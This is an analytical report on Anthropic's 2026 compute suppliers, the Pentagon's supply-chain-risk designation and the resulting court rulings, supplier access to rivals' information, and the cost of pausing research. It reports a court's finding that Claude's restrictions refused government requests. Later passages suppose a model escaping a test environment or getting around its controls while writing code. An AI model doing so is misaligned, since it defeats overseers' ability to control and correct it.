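Meta already owns vast numbers of Nvidia GPUs, and was planning to rent some of its computing power to other companies only months after it agreed to rent TPUs from Google. This can happen because large companies often have too much capacity of one kind, or in one place, and too little of another. Meta's plan to rent out capacity also suggests that it wanted TPUs for their price or performance, or to bargain with Nvidia, more than because it had run out of machines.

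### Anthropic's talks with Meta

The New York Times reported on 17 July 2026 that Anthropic might lease computing power from Meta. Anthropic made the first approach in June and was interested in a Meta data centre in Georgia, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026), a Russian summary of the report. Anthropic would pay in monthly instalments over two years. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) described a deal worth more than $10 billion, while Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* gave $10 billion as the maximum.

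*Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta wanted to start a cloud business to earn something from its $145 billion of spending on AI infrastructure. Meta's early talks with Anthropic might not have led to a deal. Neither company appears to have announced one since, so Meta does not yet belong on the list of Anthropic's suppliers.

Even a completed deal would have replaced only a small part of what Anthropic gets from SpaceX. Spending $10 billion over two years works out to about $417 million a month, or 13% of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX from December. That amount would rent about 110,000 GPUs at the price in Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, or about 50,000 at the price Google pays. Anthropic would also have added another competitor to its suppliers, although one whose decisions would not depend on Musk.

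### Whether mutual dependence restrains these companies

A company that could suffer retaliation has a reason not to harm a rival. This protects a customer lab only if the lab can do serious damage in return before it runs out of computing power. The table gives estimates of how each company would fare if its supplier, or in SpaceX's case its customer, ended the relationship.

| Company | What it would lose | How quickly it could replace the loss | What it could do in return |
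|---|---|---|---|
| Google, as SpaceX's customer | about 110,000 GPUs | probably within weeks, by moving work to its own chips and delaying other projects | stop paying; refuse to rent more |
| SpaceX, if Google left | about $11 billion a year | probably within months while chips are scarce | rent the machines to another competitor of Google |
| Reflection, as SpaceX's customer | access to newer chips for training its models | possibly many months | stop paying, which would hardly affect SpaceX |
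| OpenAI, as Google's customer | an undisclosed part of its capacity | partly at once through other suppliers, if they have room | move its spending elsewhere |
| Meta, as Google's customer | rented TPUs | fairly quickly for work that can run on its own GPUs | buy more from Nvidia; cancel plans to buy TPUs |

Google and SpaceX come closest to depending on each other equally. If SpaceX gave notice, Google would have 90 days to move its work, and SpaceX would have 90 days to replace a customer that pays $2.8 billion a quarter. SpaceX would be reluctant to lose that revenue, which equals about 19% of its total for the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, which would lose value if a dispute damaged the company.

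But the balance exists mainly because neither company needs the other very much. Google could threaten to leave to get a lower price, and SpaceX could threaten to rent the chips to someone else to get a higher one. Neither threat would make the other company abandon a model or change its safety policy. If SpaceX lawfully ended the chip contract, Google could retaliate through the cloud partnership the two have had since 2021, but breaking that contract would expose Google to a lawsuit and alarm its other cloud customers.

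Customers with similar exit terms can face different risks, as Reflection's contract with SpaceX shows. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for access to Nvidia's GB300 chips at Colossus II, and either company can leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Google and SpaceX have almost the same rights to end their contract, but Google can fall back on its own data centres, while Reflection would have to find another supplier with modern chips to spare. Losing Reflection's payments would hardly affect SpaceX, since they equal only about 3% of its third-quarter revenue. But if SpaceX gave 90 days' notice, Reflection could have to abandon a training run, whereas Google would probably only have to rearrange its computing work.

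Anthropic is between these two extremes. Its rent gives SpaceX a stronger financial reason to keep it as a customer than to keep Google, but losing the machines would hurt Anthropic sooner and far more than it would hurt Google. Anthropic's threat to stop paying would be even weaker if Google were waiting to rent the same machines.

OpenAI has more alternatives to Google than Reflection has to SpaceX, but it has no obvious way to punish Google except by spending less. Google might accept the lost revenue if enough ChatGPT users moved to Gemini. OpenAI is protected mainly by the number of its suppliers, which helps only if at least one of them has spare machines when OpenAI needs them.

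A lab with several suppliers may find them all short of computing power at once, because they rent it from one another. Suppose SpaceX wanted its chips back for Grok in the spring of 2027 and gave notice to both Google and Anthropic. Anthropic would ask Google for extra TPUs just when Google needed more itself. Google would still owe Anthropic the capacity in their existing contracts, but would have little reason to offer more.

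A dispute between two companies can also affect a third. If Meta did lease machines to Anthropic, and Google then delivered Meta's TPUs late, Meta might want its own GPUs back when Anthropic's lease came up for renewal. Anthropic would have no contract with Google under which it could complain about the delay. It could retaliate against Meta only by taking its business elsewhere, which would not bother Meta if it already wanted the machines back. Such shortages tend to fall on whichever lab has the fewest machines of its own, since Google and Meta can each reserve machines for their own models before they renew a competitor's lease.

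Alphabet's shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic give it a reason to oppose a break between them. But Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX, so Alphabet could object to a break but not prevent one. Google could do more by offering Anthropic replacement chips, if it were willing to take them from Gemini.

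## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and its cloud suppliers

Anthropic's cloud suppliers also work for the US military, which gave the government a possible way to pressure Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Taken literally, the order would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between their defence contracts and renting computers to Anthropic. The legal documents that followed were much narrower, and all three companies kept working with Anthropic.

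### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI would make possible. Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military.

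Anthropic's restrictions were contractual. It could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

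### What Hegseth announced and what the law allowed

A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth wrote on X that companies doing business with the military could not "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Such a ban would cover renting chips to Anthropic, investing in it or selling Claude to a bank.

The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, covered much less. It relied on section 3252, a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and stop its other contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency. A Pentagon memo of 5 March ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products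 from all of its systems within 180 days and to add the ban to defence contracts.

Both laws concern what the government buys. The Pentagon can object if Microsoft sells it a product containing Claude, because Anthropic's technology would then enter a military system. But nothing made by Anthropic reaches the Pentagon when Microsoft rents computers to Anthropic, so neither designation appears to restrict Anthropic's supply of computing power.

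| Measure | What it restricted | Would it stop a cloud company renting computers to Anthropic? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | no | blocked for the agencies that had acted on it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | all business between military contractors and Anthropic | yes, if taken literally | blocked |
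| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | no | struck down in August |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act | Anthropic's products in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | no | in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no law gave Hegseth the power to ban contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, but it did not withdraw his order. At a hearing in March, its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the order and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed".

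Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly, because it has wide freedom to choose its contractors. A cloud company that lost a defence contract this way would find it very hard to prove why. The suppliers therefore took some risk by staying with Anthropic, even though the law favoured them.

### What the suppliers did

By 6 March, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all told reporters that they would keep selling Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. They waited until the formal designation arrived and relied on its narrower scope. Google's spokesperson said the company understood that the designation "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion. The company kept Claude in Microsoft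 365, its GitHub coding service and its AI Foundry platform for everyone except the Pentagon, as The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reported.

*Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reports that Amazon helped customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its own cloud. Amazon could therefore obey the designation and keep those customers.

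These statements were about selling Claude and did not mention the computers that the three companies rent to Anthropic. The companies' contracts are better evidence of how the dispute affected those rentals. Google and Amazon signed their large new contracts with Anthropic in March and April, during the dispute, and Microsoft's has apparently grown since. There is no sign that any of them interrupted Anthropic's existing service. By April, however, a court had temporarily blocked Hegseth's order, so at least some of these deals involved less legal risk than they would have in early March.

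Microsoft went furthest in supporting Anthropic. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed a brief in the California case asking the judge to suspend the designation for existing contracts (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given contractors no time, even though they would have to find and rebuild every product that used it. Microsoft also warned that the government might later try to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic, as Hegseth had said it would.

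Microsoft was cautious about the underlying dispute in its brief. It wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control". This position is narrower than Anthropic's restriction, which would also prevent Claude from choosing and attacking targets by itself in a war that people had started. Microsoft stressed its support for the military and urged the two sides to negotiate. It described itself as a Pentagon contractor whose products include Claude, but did not mention that it also rented computing power to Anthropic and had agreed to invest in the company.

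Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have filed a brief in its own name. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lists none of the three companies among Anthropic's supporters. It does list several trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Amazon and Google may have supported Anthropic through an association, which would have exposed them much less than signing a brief themselves.

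### Customers were more cautious than suppliers

Some of Anthropic's customers reacted more strongly than its suppliers. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other models, Fortune (2026) reported. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The ruling for the government in the second case did not require contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely, but lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested they consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

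Lockheed said it expected the designation to have minimal effects because it did not depend on any single model. Many customers are probably in a similar position and can easily switch to a competitor if Claude seems risky. But a cloud company that dropped Anthropic would lose billions of dollars a year in revenue.

A government may be able to damage Anthropic's supply of computing power without pressuring its suppliers. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. It would still owe its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so losing customers would make its computing power harder to afford.

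### The two court cases

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because they rested on different laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. It challenged the designation under section 3252 before Judge Lin in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. It challenged the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

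Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin did not consider a company a saboteur for openly refusing a contract term. She also noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a new contract.

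The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused to pause the second designation in April (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026) and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The outcome differed partly because the Supply Chain Security Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary.

The two courts also saw Anthropic's conduct differently. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic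 for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Katsas's reasoning could affect other AI developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could use a lab's ordinary safety training to help justify excluding that lab. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

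On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

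Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's August ruling in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban.

### How far the suppliers protected Anthropic

Hegseth's order supports the worry that a government could punish a lab for its safety policy by threatening the lab's suppliers. The Pentagon did not directly control Anthropic's computers, but it was a customer of the companies that owned them. A neocloud with no defence contracts would have had much less to fear from the order. The danger comes from the supplier's business with the government, so it would exist even if Google and Amazon had never built models of their own.

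The threat did not separate Anthropic from its suppliers, but the suppliers never had to choose between Anthropic and their defence contracts, as Hegseth had said they would. The formal designation, issued within a week, let them keep both. If they had stopped supplying computing power anyway, Anthropic could probably have sued them for breach of contract.

A lawful order would be much harder to resist. All three suppliers removed Claude from Pentagon work when the designation required it, and Amazon helped its customers switch away from it. If Congress let the government bar contractors from renting computers to a particular lab, the suppliers would probably obey such an order too. They might object in court first, as Microsoft did, but a valid order would normally excuse them from their contracts with the lab.

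Lin's injunction, rather than the suppliers, blocked Hegseth's order, though evidence from the industry helped to persuade her. She cited a brief from trade associations reporting that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. Microsoft's support helped Anthropic, but Microsoft was also protecting its own products. The suppliers' conduct suggests that large companies will not abandon a valuable customer because of a threat they believe to be unlawful, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept serious losses to defend that customer's safety policy.

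The case is an even weaker guide to what a supplier would do if it stood to gain from its customer's loss. Google, the closest competitor of the three, kept supplying Anthropic, but it had no lawful excuse to stop, and it owned shares in the company. It may also have gained from the designation without acting against Anthropic. The online commentary *The Brief That Wrote Itself* reported that the Pentagon was moving Anthropic's classified work to Google, OpenAI and xAI, although this is weak evidence.

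SpaceX would have been a better test because it does a great deal of business with the government. Its AI division, xAI, had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, as had OpenAI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. But SpaceX did not announce its first compute deal with Anthropic until May, after Lin had blocked Hegseth's order, so it had no computing power to withhold when the order came.

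A similar dispute in 2027 could turn out differently. Google and Amazon would probably still need a legal reason to stop supplying Anthropic, but SpaceX will soon be free to stop on 90 days' notice. If an official privately asked SpaceX to drop Anthropic, the company could agree without a court considering whether the request was lawful, and outsiders would have little chance of learning the real reason.

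## What a supplier can learn from a rival's use of its machines

A company that rents computers to a rival AI lab knows how much capacity the lab has ordered and can often tell when the lab is training a model. It may also learn how the lab's engineers work from the faults they report and the chip changes they request. It should not be able to see the lab's models or its users' data unless the lab agrees. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could use such information to compete with it, though some kinds would help a competitor far more than others.

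### Four kinds of information

Commercial information covers a lab's orders, forecasts and spending. A supplier needs some of this to decide how many data centres to build, but it sees only the business the lab does with it. If Anthropic used fewer of Google's machines one month, Google could not easily tell whether demand for Claude had fallen or Anthropic had moved work to Amazon.

Operational information comes from telemetry, the readings that a data centre collects to keep its machines running. These include power draw, temperature, network traffic and how busy each chip is. A supplier can use them to tell when a lab is training a model and on how many machines, but they don't contain any part of the model.

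A lab's engineers tell the supplier's engineers which parts of a chip are too slow, which software fails and what they would like from the next generation. This feedback can give the supplier hints about the lab's plans. For example, a lab that keeps asking for more memory on each chip may be planning larger models or ones that handle longer documents.

The most sensitive information is a model's weights, the lab's source code and its users' data. A competitor with the weights could run the model, and one with the code could learn how to train a similar model.

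The table compares what a supplier can see in three situations. They can overlap, since Anthropic uses Amazon's own chips through Amazon's cloud.

| Information | Ordinary cloud service | Lease of a whole site | Chips the supplier designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | the lab's orders and bills with that supplier | the size and cost of the site, and requests to expand it | orders and forecasts for the chips, even in other companies' buildings |
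| Operational | power, network traffic and use of each machine | the site's total power and traffic; chip readings if the supplier manages the machines' software | whatever the data centre's operator sees, if the supplier is also the operator; otherwise perhaps fault reports |
| Technical | faults and requests for support | faults and repairs | detailed feedback on speed, software and future designs |
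| Weights, code and user data | nothing, unless safeguards fail or the lab agrees to share | the same, though the lab may control more of the software | the same, but the lab also has to trust the chip's security features |

A lab that leases a whole site may be able to manage more of its own software, which would let the supplier see less of what happens inside each machine. But if nobody else uses the building, its power use reflects that lab's work alone. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so SpaceX can presumably tell from the site's power use when Anthropic is busy.

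A chip designer can also learn about machines in data centres that it does not run. Google will probably not see telemetry from the data centres that Anthropic plans to lease, but it will have some idea of how many TPUs Anthropic has ordered. Google could also learn what Anthropic is working on when Anthropic asks for help with the chips' software.

### What the US competition study found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is the most detailed account of what suppliers have received. In January 2024, the FTC, which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to answer questions and hand over internal documents about their partnerships. The companies supplied material until September, and FTC staff published their findings the following January.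 The staff did not assess whether anyone broke the law. They removed names and blacked out many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company did what.

The staff found that suppliers learned far more than they needed to keep the machines running. At least one tracked its partner's weekly revenue and knew how many customers bought access directly from the lab. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. One supplier compared its partnership to a crystal ball that showed what AI developers would need from data centres in the years ahead.

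Much of the technical information passed between companies through their employees. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could work inside the other, and a company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Suppliers also gained direct access to details of the labs' newest models and development methods. At least one supplier wanted this access partly because its own models were behind, and it saw the partnership as a "bridge" until they became competitive.

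These exchanges were mostly deliberate. A lab might accept them because joint work would give it faster chips, or because the supplier was also paying for much of its research. Even when a lab shares information willingly, the supplier can use it in its own models. In an internal document, one of the companies warned that suppliers might end up "cloning" their partners' research.

At least one partnership also let the supplier's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the supplier notice of important decisions before the public heard about them. The companies used these rights to different degrees.

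A lab that disliked how a supplier used the lab's information might find it hard to leave. The staff pointed to four obstacles: spending commitments, exclusive contracts, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and software that works only on one company's chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. For Anthropic today, the minimum payments in its cloud contracts are probably a bigger obstacle than chip-specific software.

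FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the staff's study but objected to its section on possible effects, which covers switching costs and sensitive information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak shared his concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), though she valued the new detail on how the partnerships worked.

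The two commissioners' criticism of the predictions is fair, since the staff wrote that judging the effects on competition was beyond the study. But neither commissioner dissented from the earlier section that contains most of the evidence on information sharing and consultation.

Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, took a stronger line, saying in an FTC press release that partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Ferguson replaced her as chair within days. That August, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, still described the study's significance as uncertain.

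### The UK merger decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to decide whether each supplier had gained enough influence over the lab for the deal to count as a merger. A supplier can learn a great deal about a lab without influencing it, so the CMA's decisions are only indirect evidence of what suppliers can learn.

In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA reached no conclusion about Amazon's influence over Anthropic because the deal was too small for it to review. Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied a quarter of the UK total. But Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and the companies were developing Trainium chips together.

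Google had a similar right to advise. The CMA still concluded in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. Other investors had much the same right, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, mostly on technical matters. This suggests that Google was not directing Anthropic's business, but a competitor could still learn something useful from technical discussions.

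Google's right to advise appears in a side letter whose first version dates from October 2022. The CMA learned about these rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. If a regulator can miss such terms for that long, other outsiders have little chance of finding them.

The CMA found much more influence at OpenAI, concluding in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but not control. Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI through the computing power it supplied. OpenAI was also contractually required to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the published decision leaves out what that information was.

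OpenAI sometimes discussed its commercial plans with Microsoft before carrying them out. In the first half of 2023, it approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the published decision does not explain why. But Microsoft had less than an hour's warning before OpenAI announced Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. A supplier that knows a lab's technology and finances well may still be surprised by its most important decisions.

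Industry and campaigners disagreed about the inquiries. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that Amazon had only a minority stake in Anthropic and no exclusive rights, so it was unlikely to gain material influence over the company. Article 19 (2024), a free-speech organisation, and other campaign groups asked for full investigations of the AI partnerships then before the CMA. They believed large technology companies had designed such deals to avoid scrutiny.

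The CMA invited comments in December 2023, opened its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* reported that the campaign group Foxglove called the CMA "defanged". According to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, wrote that nobody should read the decision as a "clean bill of health" for the partnership.

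### What power and chip readings reveal

The FTC and the CMA mainly studied information that companies had agreed to share. A supplier can also infer from the telemetry it already collects whether a rival is training or serving models. Training makes large groups of chips repeat the same cycle of work, while the workload from serving rises and falls with users' requests.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary chip readings could distinguish training from other work. They ran 162 different computing jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from each chip, such as its power draw, temperature and memory use. A program that learned from these records, without access to the models' weights or training data, made the distinction correctly about 98.2% of the time. It did almost as well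 with only five seconds of readings. It misclassified about 3% of other work as training.

The researchers wanted to help governments and cloud companies check whether AI developers follow rules on training. A competitor running the machines could collect the same readings for its own purposes. But the largest machines in the tests had eight GPUs, while a frontier lab may use tens of thousands. A large lab's work is also harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A training run can therefore include a lot of work that looks like serving users.

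Electricity meters give a supplier a rougher picture. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to recognise a large training run from a meter outside the chips. The researchers had no real measurements, so they tested it on simulated power data. Readings closer to the chips can show more. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centres in which even the stages of serving a model were distinguishable, such as reading a user's prompt and writing the reply.

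A site's total power use is harder to interpret when the site runs several kinds of work. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) simulates a data centre where serving has priority and training uses the remaining chips. The two partly offset each other, so total demand is smoother, though rapid changes remain. Anthropic reportedly schedules its training around busy hours, so its power use at a site could stay fairly level while the work changed completely.

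### A large reservation followed by steady use

Suppose a lab reserves 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months. It asks for all of them in one data centre, with fast connections between them, and then runs them at nearly full power for 90 days.

The reservation alone would suggest training, since a lab can usually serve its users from chips in several places. The chip readings would probably confirm it. The supplier could then estimate the size of the run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each performs per second, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. For comparison, a former US executive order mentioned by Rahman and Tajdari required developers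 to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

The true figure could be about twice as high if the lab used lower numerical precision, which the supplier might not know. Chips work faster at lower precision, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained some large models this way.

The supplier would know even less about the result. The lab might have trained one very large model or several smaller ones, or spent the three months on experiments. The supplier could not tell from steady use what data the lab had used or whether the model was any good. Better training methods can produce a better model with the same computing power, so a supplier that judged the lab only by its use of chips could badly underestimate it. The lab might also have done part of the work on another company's machines.

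If power use fell after 90 days, the lab might have finished the run, abandoned it, moved it elsewhere or paused it for safety reasons. The supplier would probably learn more from the lab's next order. A request for capacity to serve a model in several countries from a particular date would suggest a release, especially if the supplier was also preparing to sell the model to its own cloud customers.

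### How labs protect their models and data

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works well for stored files and for data moving between buildings. But chips normally calculate with unscrambled numbers, so encrypting a model's stored files does not protect the model while it is running.

A lab can keep its encryption keys itself instead of leaving them with the cloud supplier. Withdrawing a key makes the stored copies of the lab's files unreadable, which would be useful when a contract ends. But the lab still has to release the key to the supplier's machines whenever it wants to use the files there.

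Isolation keeps one customer's programs away from another's. It protects a lab from the supplier's other customers more than from the supplier, which usually controls the isolation software. A supplier can reduce this risk by designing its machines so that its staff have no ordinary way to log in, but the lab has to trust that design or have someone check it.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the machine's owner while the chips are processing it. The hardware encrypts data in memory and gives the lab a signed report of what software is running. The lab checks this report before sending the key that decrypts its model weights. For a large training run, the protection has to cover both the thousands of chips and the connections between them.

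This is the strongest technical protection against a supplier, but it does not hide how much power the machines use or when. It also depends on the chip's designer having made no serious mistakes and left no backdoor. The designer of a TPU or Trainium chip would be a competitor. A lab that rented Nvidia chips from Google would instead rely on Nvidia for this part of its security.

These tools help little with orders, telemetry and engineers' discussions, because the supplier needs some of that information to do its job. To protect it, a lab depends on its contract, which can limit what the supplier collects, who may see it and how long the supplier keeps it. Under SpaceX's contracts, Anthropic owns its models and data, but its ownership may not cover a site's power readings, which SpaceX can take itself.

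A supplier can also forbid its cloud staff from passing customers' information to the people who build its models. This rule is hard to apply to senior managers who are responsible for both businesses. The FTC found a similar problem with investments. At least one supplier had publicly claimed that the team deciding on its investment was separate from the team negotiating the lab's cloud spending, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and the cloud spending as linked.

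Outside auditors can check some of these rules by examining records of who opened which files and testing whether cloud staff can reach a customer's machines. It would be much harder to tell whether an executive had a rival's forecast in mind when approving a new data centre.

### Release dates and safety information

A supplier that also sells a lab's models may know their release dates in advance. The FTC described at least one partnership in which the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the supplier's cloud. The supplier's engineers would have to prepare for the launch, so they would know roughly when it was coming. OpenAI's current agreement with Microsoft probably has a similar effect, since new products must normally appear on Azure first.

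If a supplier learned that a rival would release a model in six weeks, its managers might bring forward their own release. The easiest way to save time at that stage would be to shorten the final tests, including safety tests. News that a rival had only begun a long training run would create less pressure, because the release would still be months away.

Knowing a rival's plans could also slow a race down. A company that knew its rival had no launch planned could take longer over its own tests, whereas without that knowledge it might assume a launch was imminent. AI companies also release models so often that their managers feel hurried even without a leak. Neither the FTC nor the CMA published an example of a supplier changing a release date because of what it learned from a lab, so this danger is plausible but unproven.

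Renting from a competitor may also make a lab more reluctant to share safety information. If a lab found that one of its models had tried to break out of a test environment, it would have good reason to warn the supplier, whose systems might be at risk. But in giving a full warning, the lab would reveal to a competitor that it had a very capable model whose release might be late. The lab might wait until it understood the problem better, or leave out details the supplier needed.

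Commercial and safety discussions can be hard to keep apart. When Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information, and that regular meetings would cover both OpenAI's progress and cooperation on safety and security. A lab could instead send urgent warnings to a small security team at the supplier, if the team agreed not to share them with the supplier's model developers. This would work best if the team could act on a warning without explaining it to the rest of the company.

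### Whether suppliers have misused their access

At least one supplier in the FTC study had access to the outputs of a lab's models and planned to train its own models on them, which it thought could speed up its development. This is the closest the study comes to describing misuse, but the plan may have been legitimate, because some partnerships gave suppliers broad rights to use the labs' technology. The FTC staff did not report how the supplier obtained the outputs, whether its contract allowed the plan or whether it went ahead. xAI reportedly trained on Claude's outputs, but this did not depend on access to Anthropic's machines.

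Neither the FTC's staff nor the CMA reported that a supplier had secretly taken a lab's weights, code or user data from machines it was hosting. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the FTC was describing the partnerships and the CMA was deciding whether they counted as mergers. Neither was looking for theft, and both finished more than a year before Anthropic began renting from SpaceX.

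A supplier caught copying a lab's model would face lawsuits and could lose many other cloud customers who trust it with their secrets. It would risk much less by using the lab's forecasts to plan its data centres, or by using the lab's complaints about a chip to design a better one for its own models. Suppliers told the FTC that they valued their partnerships partly for this kind of knowledge, and a lab that had agreed to share it might have no grounds to object.

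## What a pause costs a lab that rents its computers

If Anthropic stopped all its research for 90 days, it would pay about $7 billion for rented computers it could no longer use for that research. If it also withdrew every Claude model, it would lose about $17 billion of revenue. The company has enough cash to survive both. It is harder to estimate how far it would fall behind its competitors, and that gap grows quickly as a pause gets longer.

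### What a lab can pause

Halting training delays a lab's next model, while customers keep using the existing ones. The lab might stop a single training run or every run above a certain size.

Halting internal use means the lab's own staff stop using a model, often one the public has never seen. A lab might do this if a model had tried to get around its controls while writing the lab's code. Staff could go back to an older model or work without one, so the main drawback is slower work.

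Withdrawing a released model cuts off paying customers, so the lab loses revenue from the first day. But the lab can then use the machines that ran the model for research or to run older models.

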